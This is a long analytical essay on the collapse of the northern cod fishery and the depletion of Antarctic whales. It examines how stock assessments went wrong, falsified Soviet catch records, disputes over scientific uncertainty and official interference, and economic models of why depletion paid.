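Trawlers' catch rates misled the cod scientists because cod gather in dense schools and skippers seek them out. Suppose 800,000 tonnes of cod are spread over 40,000 square kilometres, at 20 tonnes per square kilometre. A trawler that sweeps a tenth of a square kilometre in an hour catches two tonnes. The stock then falls to 200,000 tonnes, but the survivors crowd into 10,000 square kilometres, at the same density. A skipper who finds them still catches two tonnes an hour, although three-quarters of the fish are gone.

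A research vessel gets a different result because it trawls at places chosen in advance across the whole area. Three out of four of its hauls now come up empty, and its average catch falls from two tonnes an hour to half a tonne.

The crowding also makes fishing more destructive as the stock shrinks, because the same amount of fishing removes a larger share of the fish. A fleet that trawls for 50,000 hours takes 100,000 tonnes in both cases, which is an eighth of the larger stock but half of the smaller one.

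Myers and Cadigan, who both worked at DFO's laboratory in St. John's, found evidence of such crowding in the research surveys. They measured how unevenly the cod were distributed across the fishing grounds' 76 survey areas, with the index economists use to measure income inequality. The cod became more concentrated between 1981 and 1992, and the change began well before 1991. Overfishing may have caused this change, but this could not be proved from the surveys.

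Scientists disagree about how much damage the catch rates did to the advice. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the past stock from research surveys alone and compared the results with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This goes against the common view that DFO would have avoided disaster if it had ignored the trawlers' catch rates. It does not show that the official advice was sound, because surveys can also be misleading, as the anomalous 1986 result was.

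### Overfishing or cold water

Between 1991 and 1992, DFO's estimate of the cod that boats could catch dropped by half a million tonnes, far more than the fleets had reported catching. The early months of 1991 had been unusually cold, and the scientists who met in June 1992 suggested that a sudden rise in natural deaths might explain the loss.

Myers and Cadigan tested this idea by adding an unknown number of extra natural deaths in 1991 to the standard model. The idea at first seemed to work very well, with the model giving a natural death rate of about 2.6 for the year, enough to kill more than nine-tenths of the fish. But a similar version, in which natural deaths stayed high after 1991, required the 1991 stock to be about three times its mid-1980s size, an increase Myers and Cadigan called completely unrealistic.

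Myers and Cadigan traced the estimated rise in natural mortality to a statistical assumption. The standard model treated a survey's counts of each age of fish as independent evidence, although weather or net handling that inflates the count of one age usually inflates the others as well. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for these shared errors, the model fitted the data much better. The estimated rise shrank to 0.31 under one assumption about older fish and became a fall of 0.37 under another, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

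The corrected model also gave much higher fishing rates than the official ones. It estimated fishing mortality for eight-year-old cod at 1.11 in 1989 and 1.36 in 1990, meaning that fishing removed about 67% and then 74% of them a year. In 1990 CAFSAC had put the rate for the stock at slightly above 0.50, or about 40% a year. In the model, cod numbers declined from 1985 onwards, six years before the cold winter.

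*What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?*, by Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers (1994), reached a similar conclusion from other data. As Myers and Cadigan summarise it, the catch rates of both trawlers and gill nets declined gradually, and fishing alone could have caused the decline. The ice and cold water of 1991 were also not unusual compared with conditions from 1800 to 1950, when the stock supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year.

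Wider comparisons did not support other causes either. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (1997), Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked for a shortage of young fish in six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found none, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% drop. They also compared 20 cod stocks across the North Atlantic in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996). Fishing mortality had been very high in the years before the collapses, while the survival of young fish had not been especially low.

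The case for natural causes is stronger than these early studies suggest. When Myers and Cadigan added the data for 1993, they estimated a significant rise in natural deaths from 1991 onwards. They distrusted this result, with good reason, because most of the 1993 catch came from recreational fishing or from outside Canadian waters, where sampling was poor, and the survey had caught no cod older than eight. Cadigan later designed the model that DFO now uses. It draws on far more data, including recaptures of tagged fish, and its estimates also show a large rise. DFO's 2025 assessment puts natural mortality for cod aged five and over below 0.4 before the collapse and at 2.5 at its peak, around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, 92% of the fish would die in a year even without fishing.

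DFO's explanation accounts for some facts that are harder to explain by overfishing. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, three years after the commercial fishery closed. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not recovered, and the cod became thinner and smaller for their age. But DFO attributes the collapse of the wider ecosystem to both extreme cold and overfishing, and in its model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did through most of the 1950s to the 1980s.

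DFO's high figure for natural deaths may also include unreported catch, because a model can't distinguish a cod that starved from one that a crew threw overboard dead. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) allows true catches to be as much as 1.5 times the reported ones up to 1991 and twice the reported ones for some years afterwards. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the rise in natural deaths was really unreported catch. The older version of the model also assumed the rise from the start. Regular and colleagues tried versions without that assumption, and their estimates of the spawning stock hardly changed, so the assumption did not create the collapse in the model.

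George Rose and Carl Walters challenged DFO on this point in *The state of Canada's iconic Northern cod* (2019). They used DFO's data in a more traditional model that works back from the catches, and found that overfishing was a much more important cause. According to *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?*, in the Newfoundland news site The Independent, they suggested that foreign fleets' unreported catches and the small fish that Canadian crews discarded might account for part of the decline. They also estimated a smaller stock, of about 300,000 tonnes in 2015, compared with DFO's 500,000, and about 250,000 in 2017. Rose and Hutchings later argued that such a surge in natural deaths would be unprecedented for a fish that lives and breeds as cod do.

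In a commentary for a University of Washington website on fisheries, Hutchings also argued that scientists had wrongly presented overfishing and the environment as competing causes, because a small stock with few old fish reacts differently to cold water. The evidence best supports this view, since cod had survived similar cold for decades before the trawlers came. Fishing had removed most of the adults by 1991, and natural deaths, unreported catches or both then removed much of what was left.

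### Whether the advised catches would have saved the cod

Before 1989, obeying the scientists would not have helped, because the government was already doing so. The question is how much lower the catch needed to be. Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021), in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, give the nearest thing to an answer. They collected catch figures from 1508 to 2019 and fitted a simple model in which the stock grows quickest at half its natural maximum:

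next year's stock = this year's stock + r × stock × (1 − stock/k) − catch

The maximum stock size, k, was estimated at 6 million tonnes and the growth rate, r, at 0.25 a year. The largest sustainable catch is r × k / 4, or about 380,000 tonnes a year, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 490,000. By the late 1970s the stock was too small to produce that much. Schijns and colleagues estimate that it could have supported a cautious catch of about 200,000 tonnes a year. The official advice for the mid-1980s was 266,000 tonnes.

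Their model also assumes that a badly depleted stock grows more slowly than the basic formula predicts. Below a quarter of the maximum, they multiply the growth by 4 × stock/k, so a stock at an eighth of its maximum grows at half the predicted rate. This assumption greatly affects the results. The table below gives a rough calculation with their two formulas, starting from the 1.2 million tonnes that Baird and Bishop estimated for 1984. It uses the total catches in Emery's paper, with the higher Canadian estimate for 1991. For the scientists' figures, it uses 125,000 tonnes for both 1989 and 1990, although they gave no tonnage for 1990, and 100,000 for 1991.

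| Catches from 1984 to 1991 | Stock in 1992 if growth slows when cod are scarce (tonnes) | Stock in 1992 if it does not (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual catches | 330,000 | 1,260,000 |
| Actual to 1988, then the scientists' figures | 690,000 | 1,610,000 |
| 200,000 a year throughout | 1,030,000 | 1,730,000 |

If growth slowed, the recorded catches were enough to cause a collapse. In that case, following the scientists' advice from 1989 would have left about twice as many cod in 1992, but the stock would still have been shrinking. If growth did not slow, the recorded catches would not have caused a collapse. Something else must have killed the cod, and a lower quota would have protected them only if the cause was unreported fishing that fell with the quota.

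The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Myers and colleagues compared 20 stocks and found that cod could still produce plenty of young when few spawners remained, which suggests that population growth need not slow. But northern cod have remained scarce even though fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004.

A second rough calculation, from Myers and Cadigan's fishing rates, is consistent with the first column. Fishing mortality for seven-year-old cod was 0.84 in 1989. If boats had caught 125,000 tonnes instead of 253,000, with the same mix of ages, the rate would have been about 0.33, still well above the target of 0.20 that the advice was meant to achieve.

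Following the scientific advice in 1989 would probably have made the collapse smaller and the recovery quicker, but not prevented a serious decline. That would have required correct advice several years earlier, and might also have required a rule that did not depend on knowing the size of the stock. Grafton and colleagues calculated in 2009 that a no-fishing reserve holding 40% of the cod would have prevented the crash, according to the economics blog post *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015). Such a reserve protects the same share of the fish even when scientists overestimate the total, if the cod stay inside it. Myers and Cadigan similarly argued from their statistics that managers should leave enough margin for the stock to survive two overestimates in a row.

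Scientists' views on the cause also affect what they now count as a healthy stock. DFO used to class northern cod as critically depleted when the spawning stock was below its 1980s average of roughly 790,000 tonnes. In 2023 it lowered the threshold to about 235,000 tonnes, based on its estimate of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch. It ended the moratorium in 2024. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod at Risk of Being Falsely Labelled “Sustainable”* (2026) points out that the cod would still be critically depleted under the old threshold. Oceana campaigns for lower catches, but DFO's figures support this point, with a spawning stock of 524,000 tonnes in 2025.

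DFO acknowledges that its threshold has tended to fall as it adds more data, while its estimates of the stock have risen. A model that starts in a poor period can make a poor stock look normal. When Schijns and colleagues used only catches since 1970, their estimate of the natural maximum fell from 6 million tonnes to 3 million. The sea may now support fewer cod, or the shorter record may leave out the years when cod were plentiful. The statistical uncertainty was too large to tell which.

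### The false Soviet catches

Whale scientists faced a worse problem, because the Soviet Union, one of the main whaling countries, had falsified its records. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a biologist who advised the Russian president, revealed that Soviet fleets had killed far more whales than they had reported. Former Soviet whaling scientists had kept some of the true figures. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) used these and other records to estimate that the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales worldwide in the twentieth century and did not report nearly 179,000 of them.

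Humpbacks in the southern hemisphere suffered most. Soviet fleets reported killing about 2,700 but actually killed more than 48,000, about half of them in the 1959/60 and 1960/61 seasons. The official statistics for 1960/61 imply that all the Antarctic whalers took only about 900 humpbacks. Scientists in Australia and New Zealand saw humpbacks vanish from their coasts in those years and could not explain the disappearance from the known catches.

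When catch reports leave out kills, the original stock looks too small, or the stock seems to have died out for no reason. Invented kills make the original stock look too large. The Soviet fleets reported more fin whales than they killed in the Antarctic, partly to hide their kills of protected whales. These invented kills were few compared with the total fin whale catch, so they distorted the scientists' figures much less than the unreported humpback kills did. The 1963 warning about fin whales therefore remains valid, but any humpback assessment made before 1993 is unreliable.

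*Evidence for increases in Antarctic blue whales based on Bayesian modelling* (Branch, Matsuoka and Miyashita, 2004) combined the corrected catch records with sightings from survey ships. It estimated that Antarctic blue whales numbered about 239,000 before whaling and about 360 (range 150 to 840) in 1973. By 1996 the population had grown to about 1,700, an increase of roughly 7% a year.

### Whether the advice would have saved the whales

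The blue whales needed protection long before the scientists formally asked for it. In 1956 the scientists considered a separate limit of 1,500 blue whales a year, barely below the catch in the season just ending. At a growth rate of 7%, it would take a stock of more than 20,000 to sustain that catch, and the rapid fall in catches over the next few years suggests there were far fewer. Obeying such a limit would have delayed the collapse slightly.

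Following the official advice would not have saved the fin whales in the 1950s. The softened figure for 1955/56 was only slightly below the actual catch. Even the unsoftened figure would have meant killing about 19,000 to 21,000 fin whales a year if the mix of species had stayed the same, about as many as the outside scientists later thought a recovered stock could yield. This supports Holt's verdict that the advice was far too optimistic. There was similar optimism in the early 1930s, when, Holt writes, some people sincerely believed that the companies' agreed limits of 17,000 to 18,600 units were sustainable.

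Following the 1963 advice to catch 5,000 fin whales a year would have spared some 12,000 over two seasons, since official statistics put the Antarctic catch at about 14,400 in 1963/64 and 7,800 in 1964/65. But a catch of 5,000 would only have held the stock at its depleted size, and by 1969 most of the scientists thought the sustainable catch was no more than 3,300.

A strict limit on fin whales alone might even have left sei whales worse off, because it would have given the fleets a reason to turn to them sooner. The scientists had no estimate for sei whales in 1963. When the fleets did turn to sei whales, they killed at least two and a half times as many in a single season as the scientists later thought sustainable.

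These calculations assume that a lower limit would have reduced the catch, which no population model can show. Many commissioners in 1963 expected the whaling countries to object to a lower limit, and the Soviet fleets were already killing whales in violation of the commission's rules. After the commission protected blue whales, the Soviet fleets killed thousands of them, mostly pygmy blue whales.

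## Studies of the scientists and the use of uncertainty

Reconstructions of the stocks show that the scientists were often wrong, but not why. Historians and sociologists have looked for the reasons in the committees' work, and some of the scientists have given their own accounts. Critics accuse some scientists in whaling of exaggerating the uncertainty, and the government department in the cod fishery of concealing it.

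### The charge against the Dutch scientists

In *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty* (2001), the Norwegian statistician Schweder argues that scientists twice prolonged a bad whaling policy by exaggerating scientific uncertainty. In the 1950s the Dutch disputed the decline of the fin whale, and heavy whaling continued. In the 1990s, according to Schweder, a minority on the Scientific Committee blocked agreement on the Revised Management Procedure, the committee's formula for safe catches, and the ban continued. He calls both outcomes mismanagement because the commission allowed unsustainable catches and later forbade sustainable ones.

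Schweder, a member of the committee, also accused the Dutch of scientific misconduct, which he defined as deliberately stirring up controversy in a decision-making body for reasons unrelated to science. He presented the accusation to the committee in 1992, and Holt wrote a rebuttal. A journal later accepted a version of Schweder's paper, but the publisher refused to print it after threats of libel suits.

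The charge depends on what the Dutch scientists intended, and there is little evidence of that. Their doubts suited their government and its whaling company. But governments chose their own scientists, and Holdgate writes that some seem to have picked people whose views suited the national goal. A government could therefore get the advice it wanted by appointing an honest sceptic. Slijper, the main Dutch dissenter, was also right that nobody could yet tell a whale's age reliably.

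It is also unclear how much the Dutch doubts mattered. Britain objected to the lower limit in 1958 despite its own commissioner's warning about fin whales, and in 1963 the commission set a limit four times the outside scientists' figure. Governments were willing to allow too much whaling even when they accepted the science. The Dutch probably had more influence inside the committee, where disagreement made it harder for the majority to recommend a number.

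*Science whaling and international conservation* (University of Washington Press, 2014) compares the fin whale dispute with the argument over whether climate scientists agree about global warming. The comparison makes the whaling majority's case look stronger than it was, because the majority's own evidence was poor.

Schweder's second charge is harder to reconcile with the record. When Hammond resigned as the committee's chairman in 1993, he complained that the commission had rejected its scientists' united advice. A minority may have caused delay at another stage, but that year the commission itself refused the formula.

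Schweder and Holt were also on different sides of the later dispute over the whaling ban. Schweder worked in Norway, which objected to the ban and kept whaling. Holt, in *Who really threatens whales and seals*, welcomed the ban and warned that without it the commission might preside over the near extinction of minke whales. Even the ban's proposer, however, thought the southern minke whales were safe.

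### The same doubts on both sides

Heazle, whose book Holdgate reviewed, blames governments. In *Scientific uncertainty and the International Whaling Commission* (2004), he points out that delegates used gaps in the science to oppose lower catch limits before the industry declined in the 1960s. By the 1970s, former whaling nations and others were citing many of the same gaps to argue for a complete end to whaling. Heazle argues that science can never provide certainty, so governments can always find some doubt to cite, and they use scientific advice when it serves their purposes.

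This explains the reversal better than Schweder's account does, because the doubts had stayed much the same, but many of the governments citing them no longer had whaling fleets. It also explains how the commission could ignore a firm estimate in 1963 and united scientific advice in 1993.

Heazle's argument is hard to test, because one can always say after a decision that the government wanted it all along. Heazle also treats using doubt to justify larger catches as equivalent to using it to justify smaller ones, although doubt is usually a better reason for catching less. Suppose a stock can sustain a catch of either 5,000 or 15,000 whales a year, and nobody knows which. If whalers take 15,000 and the true figure is 5,000, the stock shrinks by 10,000 in the first year. If they take 5,000 and the true figure is 15,000, the stock grows by 10,000, and whalers can catch many of those animals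 later.

The Dutch could reasonably say that the evidence was weak, but that did not mean the catch should stay high. A whaling company with debts might still prefer the larger catch, though its reason would be financial.

By 1993 the other side had a weaker case for citing uncertainty, because the new formula already lowered the catch limit when stock estimates were uncertain. Rejecting the formula on those grounds meant counting the same uncertainty twice.

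According to Holdgate, Heazle argues that economics wins whenever it conflicts with science. The whaling countries' defeat in 1982 counts against that view, at least if "economics" means the economic interests of whalers. Holdgate thinks Heazle's book relies too heavily on the official record and gives the conservation movement too little credit. He adds that some scientists who have advised governments will think it unfairly dismisses their influence.

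Peterson explains the commission's two major policy changes, the stricter procedure of 1974 and the ban of 1982, partly by whether governments listened to whaling managers, environmentalists or the epistemic community of whale scientists. American efforts to make other countries comply were central to both changes.

On this account, doubt about whale numbers could support one policy in the 1950s and the opposite policy in 1982 because different groups had gained influence. Scientists could still influence policy in between, and *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* counts better scientific advice as an important reason why the commission became more protective of whales before the ban. But the scientists' agreement on the new formula gained them little in 1993 and was not enough to secure a decision.

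According to Bailey (2008), the idea that commercial whaling is unacceptable never became a settled international norm, partly because no community of experts emerged to support it. Supporters of the whaling ban had enough votes to keep it in force, but they could not point to a body of scientists who agreed that all whaling had to stop.

### How cod scientists came to give one number

The best evidence about the cod scientists comes from Finlayson (1991), a master's student in sociology. *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* printed his interviews with 13 people, none of them ministers. Most were scientists, managers or press officers at DFO, the fisheries department. He also spoke to Leslie Harris, who had led the review of the cod stock, and Cabot Martin, who spoke for the inshore fishers.

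Finlayson taped the interviews and let each person correct the transcript. Nobody refused to take part or to be named, and nobody made substantial changes. He conducted the interviews around 1990, after the scientists had lowered their estimate of the stock but before the fishery closed. Hindsight about the closure therefore couldn't affect their memories, though they already had a large error to explain.

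Several scientists described pressure to sound more certain than they were. Jake Rice, who headed DFO's groundfish division in Newfoundland, said that when Canada took control of the fishery, officials asked for projections 10 or 15 years ahead. The scientists refused twice, because most of the fish that boats would be catching even four years later had not yet appeared in their data. According to Finlayson, they gave in when the government threatened to hand the job to economists. Rice joined DFO only in 1982, so he was passing on what others had told him. Larry Coady, the acting head of science, also said scientists had to make projections they knew were worthless, but he did not describe this as coercion. He thought officials and companies really wanted to know what fish to expect.

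Jean-Jacques Maguire, who chaired CAFSAC, the committee of scientists that gave the yearly advice, said an assessment was accurate to within 25% at best. An estimate of 200,000 tonnes could therefore mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. Yet managers wanted a single figure, and a change of only 5% in a catch limit caused trouble throughout the industry.

Rice said scientists had given managers a range for a couple of years, and the managers had treated it as permission to choose the highest number. Senior scientists then decided to give only the middle of the range. Maguire confirmed this and said scientists saw themselves as protectors of the fish. They hid their uncertainty partly to keep catches down.

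This was reasonable only if the middle figure was about right. For northern cod it was far too high for years. Without a range, decision-makers had little warning of how wrong it might be, and a cautious minister had no lower figure to choose. The whaling scientists who softened their advice in 1954 had also adjusted it to what they thought decision-makers would do with it.

Scientists also had to agree among themselves before they could advise anyone. Ransom Myers, then a survey specialist at DFO, told Finlayson that CAFSAC's meetings ended only when everyone reached a consensus, and that nobody could say "I don't know". Finlayson asked why an early warning from George Winters, the DFO scientist who later challenged the 1986 assessment, seemed to have disappeared. Myers said it had not, but that a dissenter had to be willing to keep fighting at meeting after meeting. He still thought the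 system probably worked better than any other he could think of. Under the earlier international commission, scientists had argued for their own countries' interests, as many did in whaling.

### Optimism and the outside reviewers

Finlayson goes further than most of his witnesses did, arguing that the cod data could support several conclusions and that DFO's scientists kept choosing the most hopeful one. Canada had promised to rebuild the stock when it claimed the 200-mile zone, and the department was heavily committed to that promise. His evidence includes estimates of fishing mortality from the 1987 review led by Alverson.

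| Year of fishing | DFO's first estimate | DFO's estimate in 1987 | The review group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1980 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1982 | 0.225 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1984 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1986 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

If the errors had been random, scientists should have revised their stock estimates upwards about as often as downwards. Finlayson found no northern cod assessment that was later revised upwards. That is good evidence of bias, but social pressure need not have caused it. Trusting the trawlers' catch rates could also have made the scientists too optimistic year after year. The two explanations are compatible, since a department that expected the stock to grow had less reason to question data that showed growth.

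The last row of the table also raises a question about the reviewers, who put fishing mortality in 1986 at about twice DFO's figure but said in their summary that the department's estimate was within the range the data supported, though at the low end. Finlayson suggests that they may have wanted to protect the standing of Canadian science or to spare colleagues they knew, and he does not think his argument depends on which is true. A simpler possibility is that they were unsure and said so. The published review doesn't show which explanation is right.

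Bernard Brown, a press officer at DFO, recalled in an interview that the department's scientists ridiculed the Keats report, the critical study that the inshore fishers had commissioned, because its authors were not fisheries scientists. Brown thought the report was a neat piece of work. He said the scientists were used to complaints about management but regarded their science as free of politics, and were shocked and angry when critics attacked it.

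Finlayson notes that witnesses who now stressed how uncertain the figures had been might be protecting themselves. Rice insisted that the scientists had never deluded themselves about the figures' accuracy. Maguire, however, admitted that in about 1980 he had believed the assessments were accurate to within about 10%. His admission is more convincing than Rice's denial because it made him look bad. Some scientists were therefore hiding doubts that others did not yet have.

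### A deleted sentence and a reprimand

The collapse of the cod led to a more serious accusation, that officials were controlling what scientists could say about its causes. Hutchings and colleagues supported this accusation with internal memoranda in their 1997 paper. One case concerned cod in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, a different stock from northern cod. Scientists had concluded in 1995 that heavier fishing was the most likely cause of that stock's decline. Their draft report for the public said that seals and environmental conditions were unlikely to be responsible.

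The assistant deputy minister for science asked whether there was evidence for that sentence and whether it agreed with the previous year's statement on seals. The regional office removed the sentence, although scientists had advised that the evidence supported it.

William Doubleday, DFO's director-general of science, replied in the same journal and then, in November 1997, before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans. He said the published report clearly blamed overfishing and discarding, and that nobody who read all of it could think the department was blaming seals. That answers the suggestion that the report misled readers about the main cause, but does not explain why officials deleted a finding that its authors wanted to keep.

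In the second case, a DFO scientist in Newfoundland told the *Globe and Mail* in an August 1995 interview that the collapse of the fish stocks had nothing to do with the environment or seals and was "simply overfishing". Two weeks later he received a written reprimand.

Doubleday told Parliament that, in an interview about a paper, the scientist had credited it with claims about seals and the environment that it did not make. He also pointed out that ten of the 14 papers cited in the scientist's defence came out a year or more after the reprimand. But the part of the reprimand that Hutchings and colleagues quote gives another reason, that the scientist's comments lacked balance and were inconsistent with the department's own status report. It also includes an instruction to respect his colleagues' conclusions in future.

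The department punished the scientist for a statement that contradicted its status report. He had overstated his case, since the department's later model shows a large rise in natural deaths in the early 1990s, but the report was one-sided in the other direction. According to Hutchings and colleagues, about half of its overview argued for environmental causes, while fishing received little more than a passing remark.

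Doubleday found only this one reprimand in the files, so such punishments were evidently rare, but even one could make other scientists careful. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, describes another incident from the same year. He and two DFO scientists had found little evidence that seals set off the collapse. A week before one of them was due to present the work at a conference, a senior official tried to stop him. The official eventually let him speak but did not let him hand out copies of the paper.

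Doubleday also said that his critics were describing the department as it used to be. Since 1993, it had opened its assessment meetings to fishers and university scientists. That is a fair answer to complaints about CAFSAC's secrecy, but not to those about the deleted sentence, the reprimand and the conference dispute, which all came after the reform.

Hutchings and colleagues criticised DFO's assessments for leaving out the risks of each catch limit. Doubleday replied that nobody included such calculations in the 1980s. He was partly right, since a full analysis of risk may have been too much to expect. But by Rice's account, DFO's scientists had already been giving managers ranges and had stopped because of how managers used them.

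The department responded by sending the Canadian media a statement that called the paper "science fiction". *Battle over fisheries policy*, an article from CAUT, the national association of university teachers, reports that officials also told DFO's scientists not to discuss the matter with journalists. Doubleday and another senior official sued Myers, who had by then left for a university, after he told a newspaper that the department suppressed papers it disliked. CAUT campaigns for academic freedom and sided with the critics, but the instruction it reports is direct evidence for part of their complaint.

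In September 1997 the department held a public forum in St. John's. Russell (1997), in *Canadian Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) Forum on Fishery Science*, complains that nearly all of the forum's prepared questions avoided the accusations. Doubleday told the audience it was totally false that DFO had played down overfishing. Tony Pitcher of the University of British Columbia said this denial did not match the evidence and that, in his own experience, the department had interfered with science.

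Not everyone there wanted to separate the scientists from the department. Doubleday argued that they had more influence inside it, where someone could speak for science when officials made decisions. Earle McCurdy, the head of the fishers' union, feared that a separate body would further isolate scientists, managers and fishers from one another. Neither argument requires officials to control what scientists publish. Michael Sissenwine, an American government scientist, suggested that scientists should stay free to contradict a minister who misrepresented their work, and be protected from punishment for doing so.

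### The two-year recovery forecast

The 1995 memoranda are about how officials explained the collapse. The July 1992 forecast of a two-year recovery affected a decision, because the government planned its payments to fishers around it.

Hutchings and colleagues compared the forecast with published estimates of the continuous growth rate, r. A stock growing at rate r is e^r times as large after a year. The department's graph implied a rate between 0.80 and 1.10, and at 1.10 the spawning stock would triple each year. Published estimates for northern cod, based on data available in 1992, were between 0.09 and 0.17.

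Only three of 20 North Atlantic cod stocks had predicted rates above 0.80. Cod in those stocks begin to breed at two or three years old, while northern cod begin at six or seven.

The department seems to have got its result by taking the estimated number of cod of each age, assuming the usual rate of natural deaths and no fishing, and multiplying the survivors by an average weight. This treated the starting numbers as exact, although the scientists had just had to cut them drastically. The graph's "high" and "low" lines came from two different models, and neither included a margin of error, though together they looked like one.

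The comparison with published rates is not quite decisive, because those rates describe growth over many years, and a spawning stock can grow faster for a short time if many young fish are about to mature. CAFSAC had hoped for such growth from the cod born in 1986. But a forecast that relied on those fish needed a clear warning, because the scientists had been wrong about young cod before.

Scott Campbell, who had headed DFO's research programme on northern cod, told Hutchings more about the forecast in 1997. He said that officials in Ottawa had asked the Newfoundland scientists for the output of their models, which two people then analysed. At a meeting before the announcement, participants strongly criticised the projections, which nobody had sent for review or discussed with the Newfoundland office. Officials replied that it was too late to change them because the graph was already in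 the minister's briefing papers.

If Campbell remembered correctly, the department published a forecast that it knew its own experts had criticised. His account does not show that anyone invented the figure for political reasons, since haste and wishful thinking would also explain the events. Hutchings mentions one possible political motive, that ministers would not have approved the payments to fishers without a promise that the payments would soon end. He offers this as an argument some people might make and cites no document for it.

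### Evidence of motive

Hutchings writes that the 1997 paper was hard to write because most of the interference he knew of left no written record. This is plausible, since officials rarely put improper instructions in writing, but missing documents can't count as evidence for either side. Doubleday told Parliament that nobody at the department's meetings about the paper reported interference with their own work, though some had heard rumours of interference with colleagues' work. Staff might have been reluctant to complain at meetings their employer had organised.

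An internal DFO document from 1993 is better evidence of what the staff thought. In it, scientists complained that the department increasingly used their work as "information of convenience" and accused its management of encouraging deception. Hutchings did not know about the document when he wrote the 1997 paper, so the two sets of complaints arose separately. They show that distrust was widespread inside the department, but not that every accusation was true.

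A memorandum is most useful for showing what an official asked for and what happened next, but it seldom shows why. The assistant deputy minister's question about seals raised both the need for evidence and a possible contradiction with an earlier statement, so the motive could have been careful editing or worry about the contradiction.

The whaling scientists' 1954 report, in which they explained why they had softened their advice, is still the clearest statement of motive in either case. They were not defending themselves against later criticism, and the admission did not make them look good. No comparable statement exists for the Dutch scientists or for the officials who approved the cod forecast.

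## Economic and bargaining models of why depletion paid

Economists look for motives by working out which choice would have served a company or government best. In one model, depletion is profitable because the animals breed slowly. In another, it results from investment in boats that have no other use. A third model concerns votes whose results the losing side can ignore. Comparing the models with catch records can show where each one fails.

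### A whale as an investment

Before the 1970s most fisheries economists blamed overfishing on open access. Nobody owns the fish, so a skipper who leaves some in the sea only leaves them for rivals, and boats keep joining until fishing no longer makes a profit. This is the "tragedy of the commons", and the obvious remedy was a single owner. In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that such an owner would never reduce a stock below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

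Colin Clark challenged that conclusion between 1971 and 1973, as Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount. (Both have written papers with Clark, and they admire the work.) Clark treated an animal in the sea as an investment. Its owner can leave it to breed, or kill it, sell it and invest the money elsewhere. Suppose the stock grows by the same basic formula that Schijns and colleagues used for cod:

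yearly growth = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the present stock, K is the unfished stock and r is the maximum growth rate. One more animal left in the sea raises the yearly growth by r × (1 − 2x/K). If that is less than d, the discount rate or yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere, killing the animal pays better. The owner stops depleting the stock when the two returns are equal:

most profitable stock = (K/2) × (1 − d/r)

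This version assumes that hunting costs nothing and the price never changes. If d is greater than r, the formula gives a negative number, and the owner makes the most money by killing every animal.

If a whale population can grow by at most 5% a year and its owner discounts future income at 10%, the most profitable number of whales to leave alive is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the unhunted stock is 200,000 whales, each worth £1,000. The largest sustainable catch is 2,500 whales a year, worth £2.5 million, from a stock of 100,000. Killing those 100,000 whales at once would bring in £100 million, which would earn £10 million a year at 10%.

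Cod grow faster. The highest published growth rate that Hutchings and colleagues collected for northern cod is 0.17. At that rate and a discount rate of 0.05, the owner keeps about 35% of the unfished stock. The table gives the most profitable stock, as a share of K, for other growth and discount rates.

| Maximum growth rate | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
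| 0.05 (the whale above) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.09 (lowest estimate for northern cod) | 39% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.17 (highest of those estimates) | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 0.25 (Schijns and colleagues' estimate) | 46% | 40% | 30% |

Every figure is below 50%, the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The owner depletes the stock without pressure from rivals, so removing rivals would not prevent depletion. Hunters who agree on shares and trust each other have a reason to hold back in a commons, but in Clark's model they have a reason to close down the business in an orderly way.

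Holt thinks the whaling countries were doing this in their long talks about quotas, whatever the participants believed. He points out that whaling profits built the Norwegian port of Sandefjord and supplied much of the capital for Norway's shipbuilding industry. The votes give his reading some support. The five countries agreed on their shares in 1962, which should have ended their race, yet a year later Japan and the Soviet Union proposed a limit far above the estimated yield. But an agreement on shares is weaker than ownership. No country could be sure that the others were keeping to it, and the Soviet fleets were in fact hiding much of their catch, so competition for a shared stock can also explain the vote.

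Clark's model fits the cod collapse badly. Canada was close to being the stock's sole owner after 1977. In the model, a sole owner with a stock growth rate of 0.17 and a discount rate of 0.05 would keep the stock at about 35% of its unfished size. That is 2.1 million or just over 1 million tonnes, depending on which of Schijns and colleagues' two estimates of the unfished stock is used. CAFSAC's estimate for 1989 was 800,000 tonnes, so such an owner would have stopped fishing until the stock recovered. Grafton, Sandal and Steinshamn reached a similar result in *How to Improve the Management of Renewable Resources*, using a fuller model of the years from 1962 to 1991. They found that the fleets had overfished the cod for much of that time, even in purely economic terms, and that Canada should have closed the fishery three years earlier. Depleting the cod was not profitable for the fishery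 as a whole, although some of the people in it may have profited.

### How harvest costs change the result

Finding each animal usually costs more as the stock shrinks, so leaving one in the sea also makes the others cheaper to catch. Economists call this the marginal stock effect, and it can matter more than the discount rate.

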